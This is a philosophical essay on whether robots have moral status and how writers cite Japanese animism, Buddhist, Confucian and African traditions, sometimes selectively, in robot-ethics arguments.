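Schröder's *Robots and Rights* sets out three reasons why the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh rejects the property view: nobody can say which property decides moral status, be certain that another being has it, or draw sharp boundaries between kinds of beings. Coeckelbergh thinks it is a mistake to imagine moral status as "a kind of moral backpack" that each being carries around. In his view, people grant moral consideration within relationships they are already part of.

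Gunkel defends a similar view. In a 2025 review essay on Gunkel's later book *Person, Thing, Robot* (2023), Hayate Shimizu explains that, for Gunkel, people respond to something first and cite its properties afterwards to justify their response. Gunkel follows the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas in reversing the ordinary assumption that people find out what something is before deciding how to treat it.

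If the relational view is right, the Japanese attitude matters directly. A robot that people treat as a member of the family would have a claim on them for that reason, whether or not it is sentient. But a relational theorist who overestimates Japanese affection for robots will be wrong about which beings have moral status as well as about Japan, while a supporter of the property view will be wrong only about Japan. If PARO's register was an honorary document, it is poor evidence that people treat PARO as family. Few people in Japan have ever lived or worked with a social robot, so most of the relationships in question do not yet exist.

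The relational view also gives nations no special role. An AIBO owner in Nagoya has a relationship with her robot dog that a neighbour who finds it ridiculous does not. The American-style military funerals that soldiers held for their bomb-disposal robots are as good an example as any from Japan. A relational theorist could drop the claim about Japanese culture without weakening the argument, though it would lose a striking illustration.

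Bad relationships, such as slavery, pose a harder problem. Slaveholders treated enslaved people as property. If treatment determined moral status, enslaved people would have lacked the status that made their treatment wrong. Gunkel does not accept this, since he cites the exclusion of slaves and women as a reason to distrust the division between persons and things. But to call those exclusions unjust, he needs some standard other than how people treated one another.

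Vincent Müller and Kęstutis Mosakas have accused relational theories of relativism on similar grounds. Gunkel answers that standards can exist without being absolute, because people keep making and revising them, and he adopts Charles Ess's "ethical pluralism" as a position between absolutism and relativism. This may answer the objection to his theory, but it does not support P4. A pluralist who accepts that societies can reach different judgements about robots must find some fault in the British judgement, beyond its being different, to call it a prejudice.

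Shimizu reads Gunkel as describing how people make moral judgements, not as telling them to base moral status on relationships. On that reading, the theory cannot support P4, because describing how AIBO owners come to care for their robots does not show whether anyone else should. Shimizu doubts that Gunkel's theory can be purely descriptive, since saying that something has moral status implies that everyone should take it into account. The essay therefore distinguishes moral status, which creates obligations for everyone, from the particular obligations that arise between one person and the being in front of them. An AIBO owner might then owe her robot something that a stranger does not.

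Shimizu tests Gunkel's theory with the case of someone who would rather save a familiar robot than a stranger's life. The theory can explain why the person feels this way. But the person may also believe that the stranger is conscious and the robot is not, and Shimizu thinks the theory still lacks an account of how this belief and the preference for the robot bear on each other. Most people would say that the person should save the stranger, and they would probably cite a property, such as consciousness, as the reason.

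Supporters continue to use Japanese cases in this way. Tamura, in *From Interiority to Interaction*, draws on Gygi's work to argue that personhood comes from interaction and does not require consciousness. Tamura notes that an AIBO can be a pet in the living room and a machine during repairs, and that its owner may see the same glitch first as a malfunction, then as mischief and later as a sign of age. This describes well how people's views of a robot change. But if "person" in Tamura's sense meant a being with moral status, a robot could lose that status just by being repaired. It makes more sense to read Tamura as describing a social role that a robot can play, which leaves open what people owe it.

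### From spirit to moral patient

P4 also assumes that someone who sees a spirit in a robot thinks that people can wrong the robot. These are separate beliefs, because people may honour, fear or thank a thing for many reasons, and only some of those reasons imply that it is a moral patient.

Reverence is the clearest case. Tamura describes Mindar, an android at the Kōdaiji temple in Kyoto. Visitors bow to it, and a priest presents it as the bodhisattva Kannon herself. A visitor who bows to Mindar is honouring Kannon. If the temple replaced the android with a newer model, the visitor might think Kannon had been given a better body, and feel no pity for the old one.

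People who fear a spirit may make offerings to protect themselves, without thinking they owe it anything. Thanks are more ambiguous, because someone who thanks her worn-out needles may believe that they served her and deserve gratitude, or she may be expressing her feelings about years of work. A belief in spirits can even make it easier to use a thing as equipment. For example, a temple held a service to release the spirits of AIBO robots before the repair company took their bodies for parts.

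One way to tell these attitudes apart is to ask whether it would be all right to smash the robot if its owner agreed, nobody else would ever know, and its spirit could not take revenge. Someone who objects for the robot's own sake thinks that it can be wronged, while someone who says yes does not, even if they believe in the spirit. No survey of Japanese attitudes to robots seems to have included the question in this form.

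In Sentience Institute's *David Gunkel on robot rights* (2022), a podcast interview, the host reports that people who thought artificial beings could have spirits also tended to give them more moral consideration. Ikari and colleagues found a similar pattern in Japan, though not in the United States. So some people who see spirits in things probably also think those things can be wronged. This is relevant to P1, but it gives no reason to think that the inference from having a spirit to being a moral patient is sound.

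### A rock, a toaster and a chatbot

Other writers appeal to a broader idea than spirits, the "Eastern" sense that all things are one. In *Robots seen from the perspectives of Japanese culture, philosophy, ethics and aida*, Nakada (2019) says that Japanese authors often talk about "oneness", a condition in which people, things and the rest of the world are not yet separate. Nakada uses this idea to interpret Japanese robots. Kureha cites a 1999 survey that casts doubt on how Eastern this feeling is. More than 70 per cent of respondents agreed that humans, animals and plants are all fellows, whether they lived in Japan, Britain or Ireland and whatever their religion.

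But suppose everything does share one nature, and that this nature gives moral status to whatever has it. Then a rock, a toaster and a chatbot all have moral status, and the chatbot's claim is no stronger than the rock's, because the premise applies equally to both. Masahiro Mori's argument from buddha-nature has the same consequence.

A holist can accept this and say that people should treat rocks and toasters with more care too. That position is consistent, and some environmental philosophers hold something like it, but it could easily count against chatbots. Gunkel points out in the interview that even an AI "in the cloud" has a body made of servers and cables, and that it contributes to climate change. If mountains and rivers matter as much as machines, protecting them may be a reason to build fewer data centres.

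Most people who cite holism want to make a claim about AI in particular, so they have to explain why the chatbot deserves more than the toaster. They may point to its properties, saying that it answers questions, seems to understand and might have feelings. Or they may point to its relationships with people, who confide in it and miss it when it is gone. Gunkel mentions experiments in which people found it disturbing to harm a robot although they had been told that it was just like a toaster, and he attributes this to the robot's social behaviour. Each of these reasons for favouring the chatbot depends on something that the rock and the toaster lack, so the reason cannot be the nature that all three share.

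Ito makes a related leap when he doubts that being human entitles people to use nature, animals, tools and robots as they please. Many Western philosophers would agree that being human is not enough to justify this. But a horse can suffer, which is a separate reason to treat it differently from a hammer.

A holist can still object to the argument that robots cannot matter morally because humans stand apart from everything else, by denying that humans do. This removes one argument against the chatbot's moral status but gives no reason to think the chatbot has it.

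Some other traditions Gunkel cites are more useful here because they are not holist in this sense. In the interview he mentions Ubuntu, a family of African philosophies in which people become persons through their community, and indigenous ideas of kinship with non-human beings. Kinship differs from oneness because people are kin to some beings and not others, so the idea allows a distinction between a rock and a chatbot. Someone still has to say what would make a chatbot kin.

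### Whether the attitude is worth spreading

P3 does not depend on whether robots have moral status. Someone might think that robots feel nothing and still want people to treat them as if they had souls, because society would benefit. Kureha considers this pragmatic argument after rejecting P1 and P2, and finds that the benefits of treating robots this way are unclear, while the risks are easier to identify.

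One risk is that praise for a "Japanese" view of robots distracts people from what is wrong with robotics in Japan. Kureha cites Robertson's interviews with Japanese roboticists, who tended to gender their robots according to stereotypes about men's and women's work without noticing that they were reinforcing those stereotypes. Talk of harmony between people and machines gives people no reason to ask why a robot receptionist looks like a young woman. It may also make robots seem a more natural answer to labour shortages than immigrants. Kureha presents these as dangers and does not measure how often they occur. But Connor Wright, summarising Kitano for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, reports that efforts to consider the ethics of robots in Japan are "not too deep", because people assume that designers will respect society's values anyway, though Wright does not treat this as a problem.

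Another risk is commercial, because a robot's apparent needs, unlike an animal's, come from a company that may profit from them. An owner who believes that cancelling her robot's subscription would wrong it is likely to keep paying. Boden and colleagues worried that once people had grown attached to a robot toy, its manufacturer could claim that the toy had needs or desires that would cost them or their families more money. They therefore wanted every user to be able to find out what a robot really is, which they compared to lifting the curtain in *The Wizard of Oz*. Kureha notes that some manufacturers have begun to design companion robots that make it obvious they are only tools, and that praise for techno-animism encourages the opposite.

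A supporter of P3 might answer that people who see life in robots will at least not attack them. In 2015 someone in Philadelphia tore the head and arms off hitchBOT, a robot that a Canadian team had sent to hitchhike across the United States. Nobody knows why, but a natural guess is that the attacker saw only a machine. Kate Darling has suggested that encouraging people to see robots as more like living things might help prevent such attacks. She adapts Immanuel Kant's argument that people who are cruel to animals damage their own character, which gives her a reason to prevent attacks on robots even if robots feel nothing.

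Kureha's evidence against this answer is *Why do children abuse robots?*, a 2016 study by Tatsuya Nomura and colleagues in which children attacked a robot even though they saw it as humanlike. The likeness may even have partly attracted them, since a child who wants to see how a victim reacts will get little satisfaction from attacking a machine that isn't humanlike.

This shows that people sometimes abuse what they see as alive, as the history of cruelty to animals had already shown. It does not rule out that the attitude has some protective effect, because the study was about children who attacked a robot and cannot measure how many others left the robot alone because it seemed humanlike. The Japanese results of Ikari and colleagues suggest that there may be some effect. Kureha's claim in the paper that such attitudes will not necessarily prevent abuse is better supported than his claim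 in the slides for his 2022 talk that seeing a robot as a mere machine is not the motive for abuse.

Kureha is also careful not to overstate the other dangers. The psychologist Sherry Turkle argues that people who get used to undemanding conversations with robots become lonelier and less able to empathise. He replies that Turkle relies on interviews, that there is not yet enough evidence of serious harm, and that some studies report benefits for people with dementia and for autistic children.

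Kureha has similar reservations about the charge of deception. Robert Sparrow argues that it is unethical to build robots that seem to care about people, because they deceive their users. Kureha points out that many people who behave as if a robot had a mind say that it does not when asked directly. They are more like an audience at a play, who cry for a character without believing that anyone has died. Small children and people with dementia may be deceived, however, and Kureha thinks that parents and carers should watch for this. He considers the habit of treating robots like animals mostly harmless otherwise, but the need for precautions in particular cases shows that nobody should simply celebrate it.

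Gunkel reaches much the same practical conclusion. He calls the tendency to humanise things a normal part of social life, which people should manage carefully and not try to forbid. But Kureha's defence of robot owners against the charge of deception creates a difficulty for P4. If owners are playing a kind of game, they are not deceived, but they also do not believe that the robot is someone they could wrong. A society whose members enjoy pretending that their robots have souls is therefore not a counterexample to the view that robots are tools.

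Kureha also gives roboticists a selfish reason to stop promoting techno-animism. As robots spread, some people will probably claim, on little evidence, that robots damage children's brains, as proponents of the popular Japanese "game brain" theory once claimed about video games. Roboticists will find it easier to demand evidence for such claims if they have not spent years making unfounded claims about techno-animism themselves.

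### Exposing an assumption

Defenders of the appeal to Japan can best reply that they wanted to show that their opponents had taken something for granted, not to prove that robots have moral status. In the interview, Gunkel says that AI ethics relies mostly on theories from a Western European, Christian tradition. He sees nothing wrong with these theories, so long as their users recognise that theirs is "not a universal position". In *Person, Thing, Robot* he traces the division of the world into persons and things to the Roman jurist Gaius, and cites Cree, Lakota, African, Confucian and Japanese ideas to show that people can think without it.

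This is a reasonable use of other traditions. People who have only ever sorted the world into persons and things may not notice that they have a choice, and learning that others sort it differently can show them that they do. The example need not prove that the alternative is better. Gunkel also warns that looking to other cultures for whatever might help with one's own problems "could turn into Orientalism", and says that philosophers should approach other traditions as students. Shimizu, who helped to bring Gunkel to Japan for two events in early 2025, thinks Japanese scholars should assess Gunkel's references to animism and to *inochi*, the Japanese word for life. Shimizu also endorses Kureha's warning against explaining the acceptance of robots by an animist culture without checking the evidence.

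However, if an example only makes an assumption visible, people still have to argue about whether the assumption is true. Supporters of the tool view do have arguments. Joanna Bryson, one of the drafters of the British principles, argues in *Robots Should Be Slaves* that the ethics of robots differs fundamentally from the ethics of other intelligent beings, because robots are artefacts. People can therefore ask what they ought to build as well as how to treat what they have built. A critic may find this argument unconvincing, but pointing out that some people feel differently about robots does not answer it.

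The assumption has also been questioned in Britain. In *Robots are not just tools*, the Sheffield researcher Tony Prescott objects that the drafters of the British principles were too sure of what future robots will be like. He argues that robots may come to combine the properties of tools with psychological capacities that people had thought only complex living things could have. Bryson and her colleagues can examine and answer this objection on its merits, which are the same whether Prescott works in Britain or Japan.

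## Citing traditions selectively

Philosophers such as Gunkel, who use other traditions to show that real societies think differently about things, need accurate examples. Much of the inaccuracy in writing about robots comes from writers who reach a conclusion on other grounds, quote a tradition to support it and leave out the parts of the tradition that contradict it.

### Selection and honest borrowing

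Everyone who uses a religion or a philosophy selects from it. In *Water, Wood, and Wisdom*, an essay on Hindu responses to environmental damage, Narayanan (2001) writes that Hindus, like people of other faiths, have been "delightfully selective" with their scriptures. Billboards for pilgrims at the temple town of Tirumala-Tirupati in South India carry the message that trees, when protected, protect us. This adapts a saying about *dharma*, or righteousness, from the Laws of Manu, an ancient legal text. Whoever wrote the billboards was using familiar words to encourage people to plant saplings, not citing Manu as proof that trees matter.

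Selective citation becomes a fault when a writer presents the tradition as independent support for a conclusion. If a lawyer interviews twenty bystanders and calls only the one who agrees with her client, that witness may be truthful, but the jury would think differently if it knew about the other nineteen. A religion with thousands of texts and centuries of commentary offers far more to choose from, so a writer who searches it for a supporting sentence will usually find one, whatever most of its followers believed.

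Writers who borrow honestly from a tradition say what they have taken and what they have changed. Swearer (2006), in *An Assessment of Buddhist Eco-Philosophy*, quotes Lambert Schmithausen, a scholar of Buddhism who began a lecture on nature by admitting that he hoped to change how people treat it. Schmithausen thought that the Buddhist ideals of non-injury, benevolence and compassion justify protecting animals, but he told his audience that none of them had a mainly ecological purpose, so readers can distinguish the ideals from his ecological use of them.

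A European case, Arne Naess's use of Spinoza, is harder to classify. Naess, a Norwegian philosopher, based deep ecology, which values nature apart from its usefulness to people, on Spinoza's work. Callicott recounts that critics quickly pointed out that Spinoza was militantly human-centred. Naess replied that Spinoza had understood the unity of nature, but that the humanism of his time kept him from seeing its full moral implications. So far this is honest borrowing, since Naess says which part of Spinoza he keeps. But he also held that Spinoza would have been a deep ecologist if he had lived during the environmental crisis. Nobody can check that claim, and the same reasoning could be used to count almost any dead philosopher as a supporter.

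### The earlier argument about nature

Environmental philosophers argued about the use of Asian traditions decades before robot ethicists did. In 1967, Lynn White blamed Christianity for the ecological crisis and praised Buddhism. According to Swearer, Buddhists and scholars of Buddhism then promoted this favourable view in Asia and the West. White was more cautious, doubting that Zen could take root in the West and proposing a Christian, Francis of Assisi, as the patron saint of ecologists.

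The geographer Yi-Fu Tuan made the historical objection a year later, in *Discrepancies between Environmental Attitude and Behaviour* (1968). Chinese writers had recommended adapting to nature, but people in China had still cleared forests on a huge scale. Some of the damage came from the same high culture that produced the ideals. Buddhists needed timber for temples and wood for cremations, and ink makers burned pines for soot. Tuan also used European examples, because he was making a general point about the gap between what people admire and what they do.

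In *Philosophy East and West*, Larson (1987) objected to the economic metaphor in the title of his own article, *"Conceptual Resources" in South Asia for "Environmental Ethics"*. Speaking of "conceptual resources" treats ideas as raw materials that one region can extract from another and process for its own use. But an idea gets much of its meaning from the other ideas around it, and may not serve the same purpose without them.

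The Hindu doctrine of oneness illustrates the difficulty. Narayanan describes how the philosophers Eliot Deutsch and J. Baird Callicott drew from it the ecological lesson that if all creation is ultimately Brahman, the supreme being, then people who hurt other things hurt themselves. Lance Nelson replied that Shankara, who developed the best-known version of the doctrine, devalued nature. Narayanan adds that the doctrine was meant for people seeking liberation from the cycle of life and death. Hindu communities based everyday life on differences of gender, caste, age and class. Anyone who cites the doctrine on behalf of machines would have to explain why it should raise their status when it did not make castes equal.

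In the other article, *Can the East Help the West to Value Nature?*, the environmental philosopher Holmes Rolston (1987) warned that the Eastern views on offer were mostly old and religious, while the Western problem was recent and partly scientific. He concluded that Eastern categories gave little guidance for specific Western decisions about the environment. The same difficulty arises with AI, because the belief that everything has buddha-nature does not settle whether a company may delete an old model.

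In *Radical American Environmentalism and Wilderness Preservation* (1989), the Indian historian Ramachandra Guha accused deep ecologists of lumping Hinduism, Buddhism and Taoism together as nature-centred religions and ignoring how actively Asian societies had managed and altered their land. He also said they wrongly claimed Gandhi, a political thinker concerned with human beings, as a forerunner. Guha compared this with older forms of Orientalism, in which the East existed to meet Western needs. He thought the deep ecologists' priorities could also do harm, since setting aside tiger reserves in India had displaced poor villagers. The Corner House's *Green Orientalism* makes a related point, quoting the historian of science Donna Haraway on a "cannibalistic western logic" that turns other cultures into resources.

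Taken literally, Haraway's phrase would condemn almost any attempt to learn from abroad. Narayanan takes a narrower lesson from Larson. She offers her Hindu texts as resources only to people who belong to a Hindu tradition in some way. She also thinks popular stories and devotion to river goddesses have done more for the environment than philosophical texts that few Hindus know.

In 2006 Swearer sorted participants in the debate about Buddhism and ecology into five overlapping groups. "Eco-apologists" say that Buddhism is ecological by nature. They cite the Jewel Net of Indra, an image of a cosmos where all things depend on one another, and point out that the Buddha's birth, awakening and death all took place under trees. "Eco-critics" reply that early Buddhists wanted release from a world they found unsatisfactory and pitied animals because animals could not become monks. "Eco-constructivists"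 such as Schmithausen build a new ethic from Buddhist materials. "Eco-ethicists" start from Buddhist ethics instead of the Buddhist view of the cosmos, and "eco-contextualists" start from particular local situations.

Masahiro Mori would fit among the constructivists, because he openly reasons from buddha-nature to conclusions about robots. Many writers who use animism to explain Japanese robotics are closer to the apologists.

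### A Buddhist robot in Shinto robes

A robot priest at a cemetery in Yokohama has become a favourite example in writing about techno-animism. Gygi traces the example to "Buddhist Monk Machine", a 1993 article in the magazine *Colors*. Geraci took it from *Colors* for his 2006 article on robots and religion, which many later writers quoted. Jensen and Blok took it from Geraci and used it in their 2013 article to illustrate a "Shinto cosmogram". Gygi remarks that they had to present the Buddhist machine as a Shinto priest to make it fit their argument.

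The Australian journalist Ben Hills had interviewed the robot's designer, Hideo Yoshino, and the chapel's curator, Tōru Sakurai, in 1993. They gave him a practical explanation. They said they did not want to put living priests out of business, but the robot "never forgets an anniversary", makes no mistakes and performs the service free of charge.

This explanation does not imply that the robot has a spirit. Tibetan Buddhists have long used prayer wheels, which repeat a written prayer each time someone turns them, and a person can value the prayer without thinking that the wheel is alive. Gygi grants that the economic motive does not exclude a religious one, and notes that Buddhism has never kept the two apart. He objects that later scholars separated the robot from its makers' concerns. A Buddhist robot is also poor evidence for an explanation that depends on Shinto.

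### Gygi cited for the view he rejects

Gygi's own work has also been cited selectively. Ikari and colleagues expected animistic people to care more about robots because, they write, people with an animistic viewpoint attribute life to robots as they do to natural creatures, so robots "are not alien to people". They cite Gygi's 2018 chapter for this claim.

Gygi describes that view in order to criticise it. He begins his abstract by summarising the common account, in which techno-animism turns machines into "non-alienating allies", and ends the summary with "or so the narrative goes". He then says he will examine the ideology behind it. The researchers' wording is similar to Gygi's summary, which suggests that they may have drawn on it and overlooked what followed.

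Ikari and colleagues immediately infer that humans and robots would then have "similar moral status", and they build a hypothesis on this inference. Readers will naturally suppose that Gygi supports it, although the citation could be defended because the sentence describes only how things look to an animist. In the same passage, they credit Anne Allison with tracing Japan's high acceptance of robots to animism, although Gygi says she carefully avoids such generalisations. They also summarise MacDorman's study as finding more affinity for robots in Japan, without adding there that respondents in both countries preferred humans.

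These mistakes do not affect the survey's results. Ikari and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance and reported findings that did not fit the popular account, such as the equal average animism scores in the two countries. But the mistakes do damage the literature, because a student who looks for support for the animist explanation will now find one of its main critics cited in its favour.

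Other writers repeat the explanation without mentioning any critics. *A(I)nimism* (2025) is a workshop paper about an art installation developed with help from a class at MIT. A visitor places an everyday object in front of a "portal" and says "awaken". A camera photographs the object, a language model generates a personality for it, and the object appears to talk. The designers say they modelled the portal partly on the *torii* gates of Shinto shrines, an open and harmless borrowing.

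Their account of Japan is weaker. They report that "some argue" that the country's comfort with blurred boundaries encourages positive attitudes to robots and AI, and cite Kitano and a 2010 magazine article called "Why Japanese love robots (and Americans fear them)". Their reference list includes neither Gygi nor Robertson. They also cite Kitano's essay, which is about Japan, for a claim about how humans in general have related to the world. For the claim that animism is still popular in Japan, they cite an article on animism and the occult in a journal of Adventist mission studies. Missionaries, like techno-animists, have reasons to find animism in Japan, though a missionary may still be a good observer.

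### Living together and dying together

Japanese writers often describe the relationship they want between people and machines as *kyōsei*, "living together". The camera maker Canon adopted the word as its corporate philosophy in 1988. People now use it for fair relations with disabled people and ethnic minorities, and some extend it to animals, the environment and AI.

During the Second World War, propagandists paired *kyōsei* with *kyōshi*, "dying together", to persuade people to sacrifice themselves for the nation. Writers who recommend *kyōsei* as a Japanese ideal for the age of robots seldom mention this.

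The wartime slogan shows that people can live together on very unequal terms, though it doesn't discredit the word *kyōsei*. A call for *kyōsei* with robots might mean that people should treat robots well, but it might equally mean that nurses should rearrange their work to suit a machine, or that citizens should accept the government's plans without complaint. Writers who know the word's history have a reason to say which they mean.

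Yasuo Deguchi, a philosopher at Kyoto University, faces a similar problem more openly. He argues that what people call "I" is really part of a "WE", and that AI should belong to this WE as a fellow, not a slave. He acknowledges that a WE can become totalitarian, hostile to outsiders and oppressive to its own members. He also accepts implications that many readers will find hard to believe, and he states them clearly enough for readers to see what agreeing with him would involve. For example, if a cyclist has an accident, the WE that bears responsibility includes the bicycle, the road and the stones on it.

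### Four tests

Readers can often detect selective citation without being experts in the tradition, by asking four questions:

- Would the conclusion change if the author removed the tradition?
- Does the author accept the tradition's unwelcome conclusions?
- Does the author cite people within the tradition who disagree?
- Does the author hold Western sources to the same standard?

If a conclusion would still hold without the tradition cited for it, the tradition is only an illustration, which is fine if the author says so. A list of traditions is misleading when it makes an argument look better supported than it is, as though Shinto, Buddhist and Taoist thinkers had each examined the question and reached the same conclusion.

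The debate over Buddhist ecology illustrates the question about unwelcome conclusions. Environmentalists like to cite the teaching that everything depends on everything else. Swearer reports Ian Harris's point that, if so, the black rhino depends on the hydrogen bomb and the rain forest on the nuclear waste dump. John McClellan made the same point jokingly, saying that anyone who talks this way about rocks, clouds and rivers should include kitchen tables, computers and nuclear reactors. Nobody has to accept a tradition whole, and philosophers use Aristotle's ethics without his defence of slavery, but they can explain why the ethics does not depend on that defence. Environmentalists who cite interdependence to protect the rhino but not the bomb need a similar explanation.

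Outsiders can easily overlook a tradition's dissenters because they tend to learn about it from its best-known admirers. Dissenting views within Western religions are overlooked too. Ikari and colleagues represent the Abrahamic religions by the passage in Genesis that gives humans dominion over other creatures. But the theologian James Gustafson, whom Swearer cites, found at least five attitudes to nature in Western theism, ranging from despotism to subordination, and thought that Jews and Christians preferred stewardship.

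Tuan's article shows that holding two traditions to the same standard means comparing ideals with ideals or conduct with conduct. Comparing Buddhist scripture with American factories would make the United States look bad, and comparing the Sermon on the Mount with the logging of Japanese forests would make Japan look bad. Naess's critics also went back to Spinoza's work to check what Spinoza had said about animals and people, and claims about Shinto should be checked just as carefully.

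A failed test shows that the tradition supports the author's conclusion less than it seems to, though the conclusion may still be true.

### The tests applied to Joi Ito's essay

Joi Ito's 2018 essay on why Westerners fear robots is a useful case because it moves directly from Shinto to the rights of robots.

His conclusion, that being human does not entitle people to exploit everything else, does not depend on Shinto, since Western philosophers have argued for it without mentioning kami. But without Shinto, the essay would no longer give the impression that a large modern society already lives by this principle. Much of the essay's persuasive force comes from that impression, although it is the part of the argument with the least evidence.

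Ito deals with unwelcome conclusions better than many writers. He includes tools among the things that people may be wrong to exploit, as a belief in spirits everywhere would imply. But he then raises the question of rights for robots and not for hammers, without explaining the difference. He also does not discuss kami that bring disaster or tools that take revenge, which would suggest caution towards robots as much as friendship.

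He cites no Japanese dissenters and relies on Osamu Tezuka and a professor whose name he has forgotten. By 2018, Toshio Kuroda's work had shown that the history of Shinto was disputed, and newspapers had reported in the 1980s that Japanese union leaders were worried about robots.

The essay is weakest at applying equal standards to the cultures it compares. It compares the Luddites, who feared for their livelihoods in the 1810s, with Japanese factory workers in the 1980s, when many employees of large companies expected to keep their jobs for life. Comparing workers from the same period with similar job prospects would tell readers more about culture.

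Ito was writing a short magazine essay and had no room to review the history of religion, which is a fair reason for not citing Kuroda. But the essay's length does not excuse the comparison with the Luddites, which he could have corrected in a sentence.

### Confucian and African sources

Similar problems arise when writers on AI turn to other traditions. In *Should Robots Have Rights or Rites?* (2023), Tae Wan Kim and Alan Strudler draw on Confucianism to argue that people should include robots in rites instead of granting them rights. They argue that rites create obligations through participants' roles. This use of the tradition is constructive because it offers an option that the usual debate about rights leaves out.

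It would be a mistake to cite Confucianism only for its views on roles and relationships, because Xunzi, a Confucian philosopher of the third century BC, ranked things by their properties. In his ranking, fire and water have energy but no life, plants have life but no awareness, and animals have awareness but no sense of what is right. Humans have all of these, which he thought made them the noblest beings in the world. A robot's place in this ranking would depend on its properties, much as its moral status does for Western philosophers who make sentience the test.

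Writers have drawn different conclusions about robots from Ubuntu. In *The Moral Standing of Social Robots* (2022), Nancy Jecker, Caesar Atuire and Martin Ajei argue that an Ubuntu ethic would give moral standing to Klara, the devoted robot in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, because of her relationships and her concern for others. In *Ethical Concerns with Replacing Human Relations with Humanoid Robots* (2022), Cindy Friedman uses Ubuntu to warn that robots could crowd out the human relationships through which people become fully human.

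These positions are compatible in principle, since a robot could have moral standing and still be a poor companion for a lonely person, but their emphasis is very different. Citing only the first paper to show that African philosophy supports moral status for robots would mislead readers, as would citing only the second to show that African philosophy opposes it.

### Why leaving traditions out does not solve the problem

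Philosophers who discuss robots in the terms of Kant, Bentham and Roman law are using traditions too, though they seldom describe them as local. A cautious writer who decides to cite no traditions may therefore still rely on some. Philosophers apply a double standard if they treat every appeal to Confucius as a claim about culture and every appeal to Kant as an argument.

In *Bridging East-West Differences in Ethics Guidance for AI and Robots* (2022), Nancy Jecker and Eisuke Nakazawa argue that official guidance draws on traditions selectively. Using a 2019 review by Jobin and colleagues of 84 documents on AI ethics, they find that the documents mostly express precautionary values, which they associate with the West, and less often the optimistic values they associate with Japan. They recommend guidance that combines both.

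They are right that guidance which calls itself international should not come mainly from a few countries. Their description of Japanese values is less secure because it relies partly on the government's "moonshot" goals, a research programme that aims, among other things, to have robots living and learning alongside people by 2050. These goals are evidence of what officials want to fund, but not of what Japanese nurses or kindergarten teachers value, and some of them have been far from optimistic about robots. International discussions that include Japan should include these differences of opinion too.

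In *Cultural Differences as Excuses?* (2020), Pak-Hang Wong warns that governments and companies can use culture as an excuse to ignore ethical demands. They can say that the local culture lacks the value in question, such as privacy, or that it has a competing value, such as a belief in state intervention. Wong also criticises supporters of a human rights approach to AI for neglecting cultural differences, because if they claim their approach is global, they have to answer people who reject its values. To do that, they need to know whether a government that speaks for "our culture" is describing its citizens' views or silencing them.

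Researchers can reduce this danger if they stop treating a country as the unit of culture. In *Towards Culturally Robust Robots* (2014), Selma Šabanović, Casey Bennett and Hee Rin Lee urged robot designers to treat culture as changing and varied rather than as a fixed set of national traits. Ornelas, Smith and Mansouri, in *Redefining culture in cultural robotics*, find that the field still largely equates culture with national culture. They object that this ignores subcultures, hides differences within cultures, and excludes refugees and stateless people. A robot designed for "Japanese culture" might not suit a Korean family that has lived in Osaka for generations, or a farming village in Hokkaido.

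Gray treats talk of Shinto and Buddhism as a vocabulary, which is another way to take cultural claims seriously. Gray prefers what the anthropologist Daniel White calls "reparative" critique, which assembles possibilities instead of dismantling claims. Gray still cites the critics Robertson, Šabanović and Kovacic. But a researcher who only assembles possibilities may never ask whether what people say about Japan is true.

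Its advantage is that its claims are narrow enough to check. One of the groups Gray studied is Robot Friendly, a volunteer scheme that began in 2020. Participating cafés and shops display a blue sticker to show that customers can bring their robots inside. Its founder, Tomomi Ota, has lived with a Pepper robot since 2014 and calls people like herself "Robot Partners" rather than "owners". Readers can find out who uses this term and what they hope to achieve with it without tracing it to ancient Japan.

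Gray asked the scheme's ambassador whether SAKURA, his companion robot, has a heart or soul. "I feel it," he said, then explained that he understood it to be a heart created by a computer. A writer looking for evidence that the Japanese see souls in machines could quote "I feel it" and omit the explanation.
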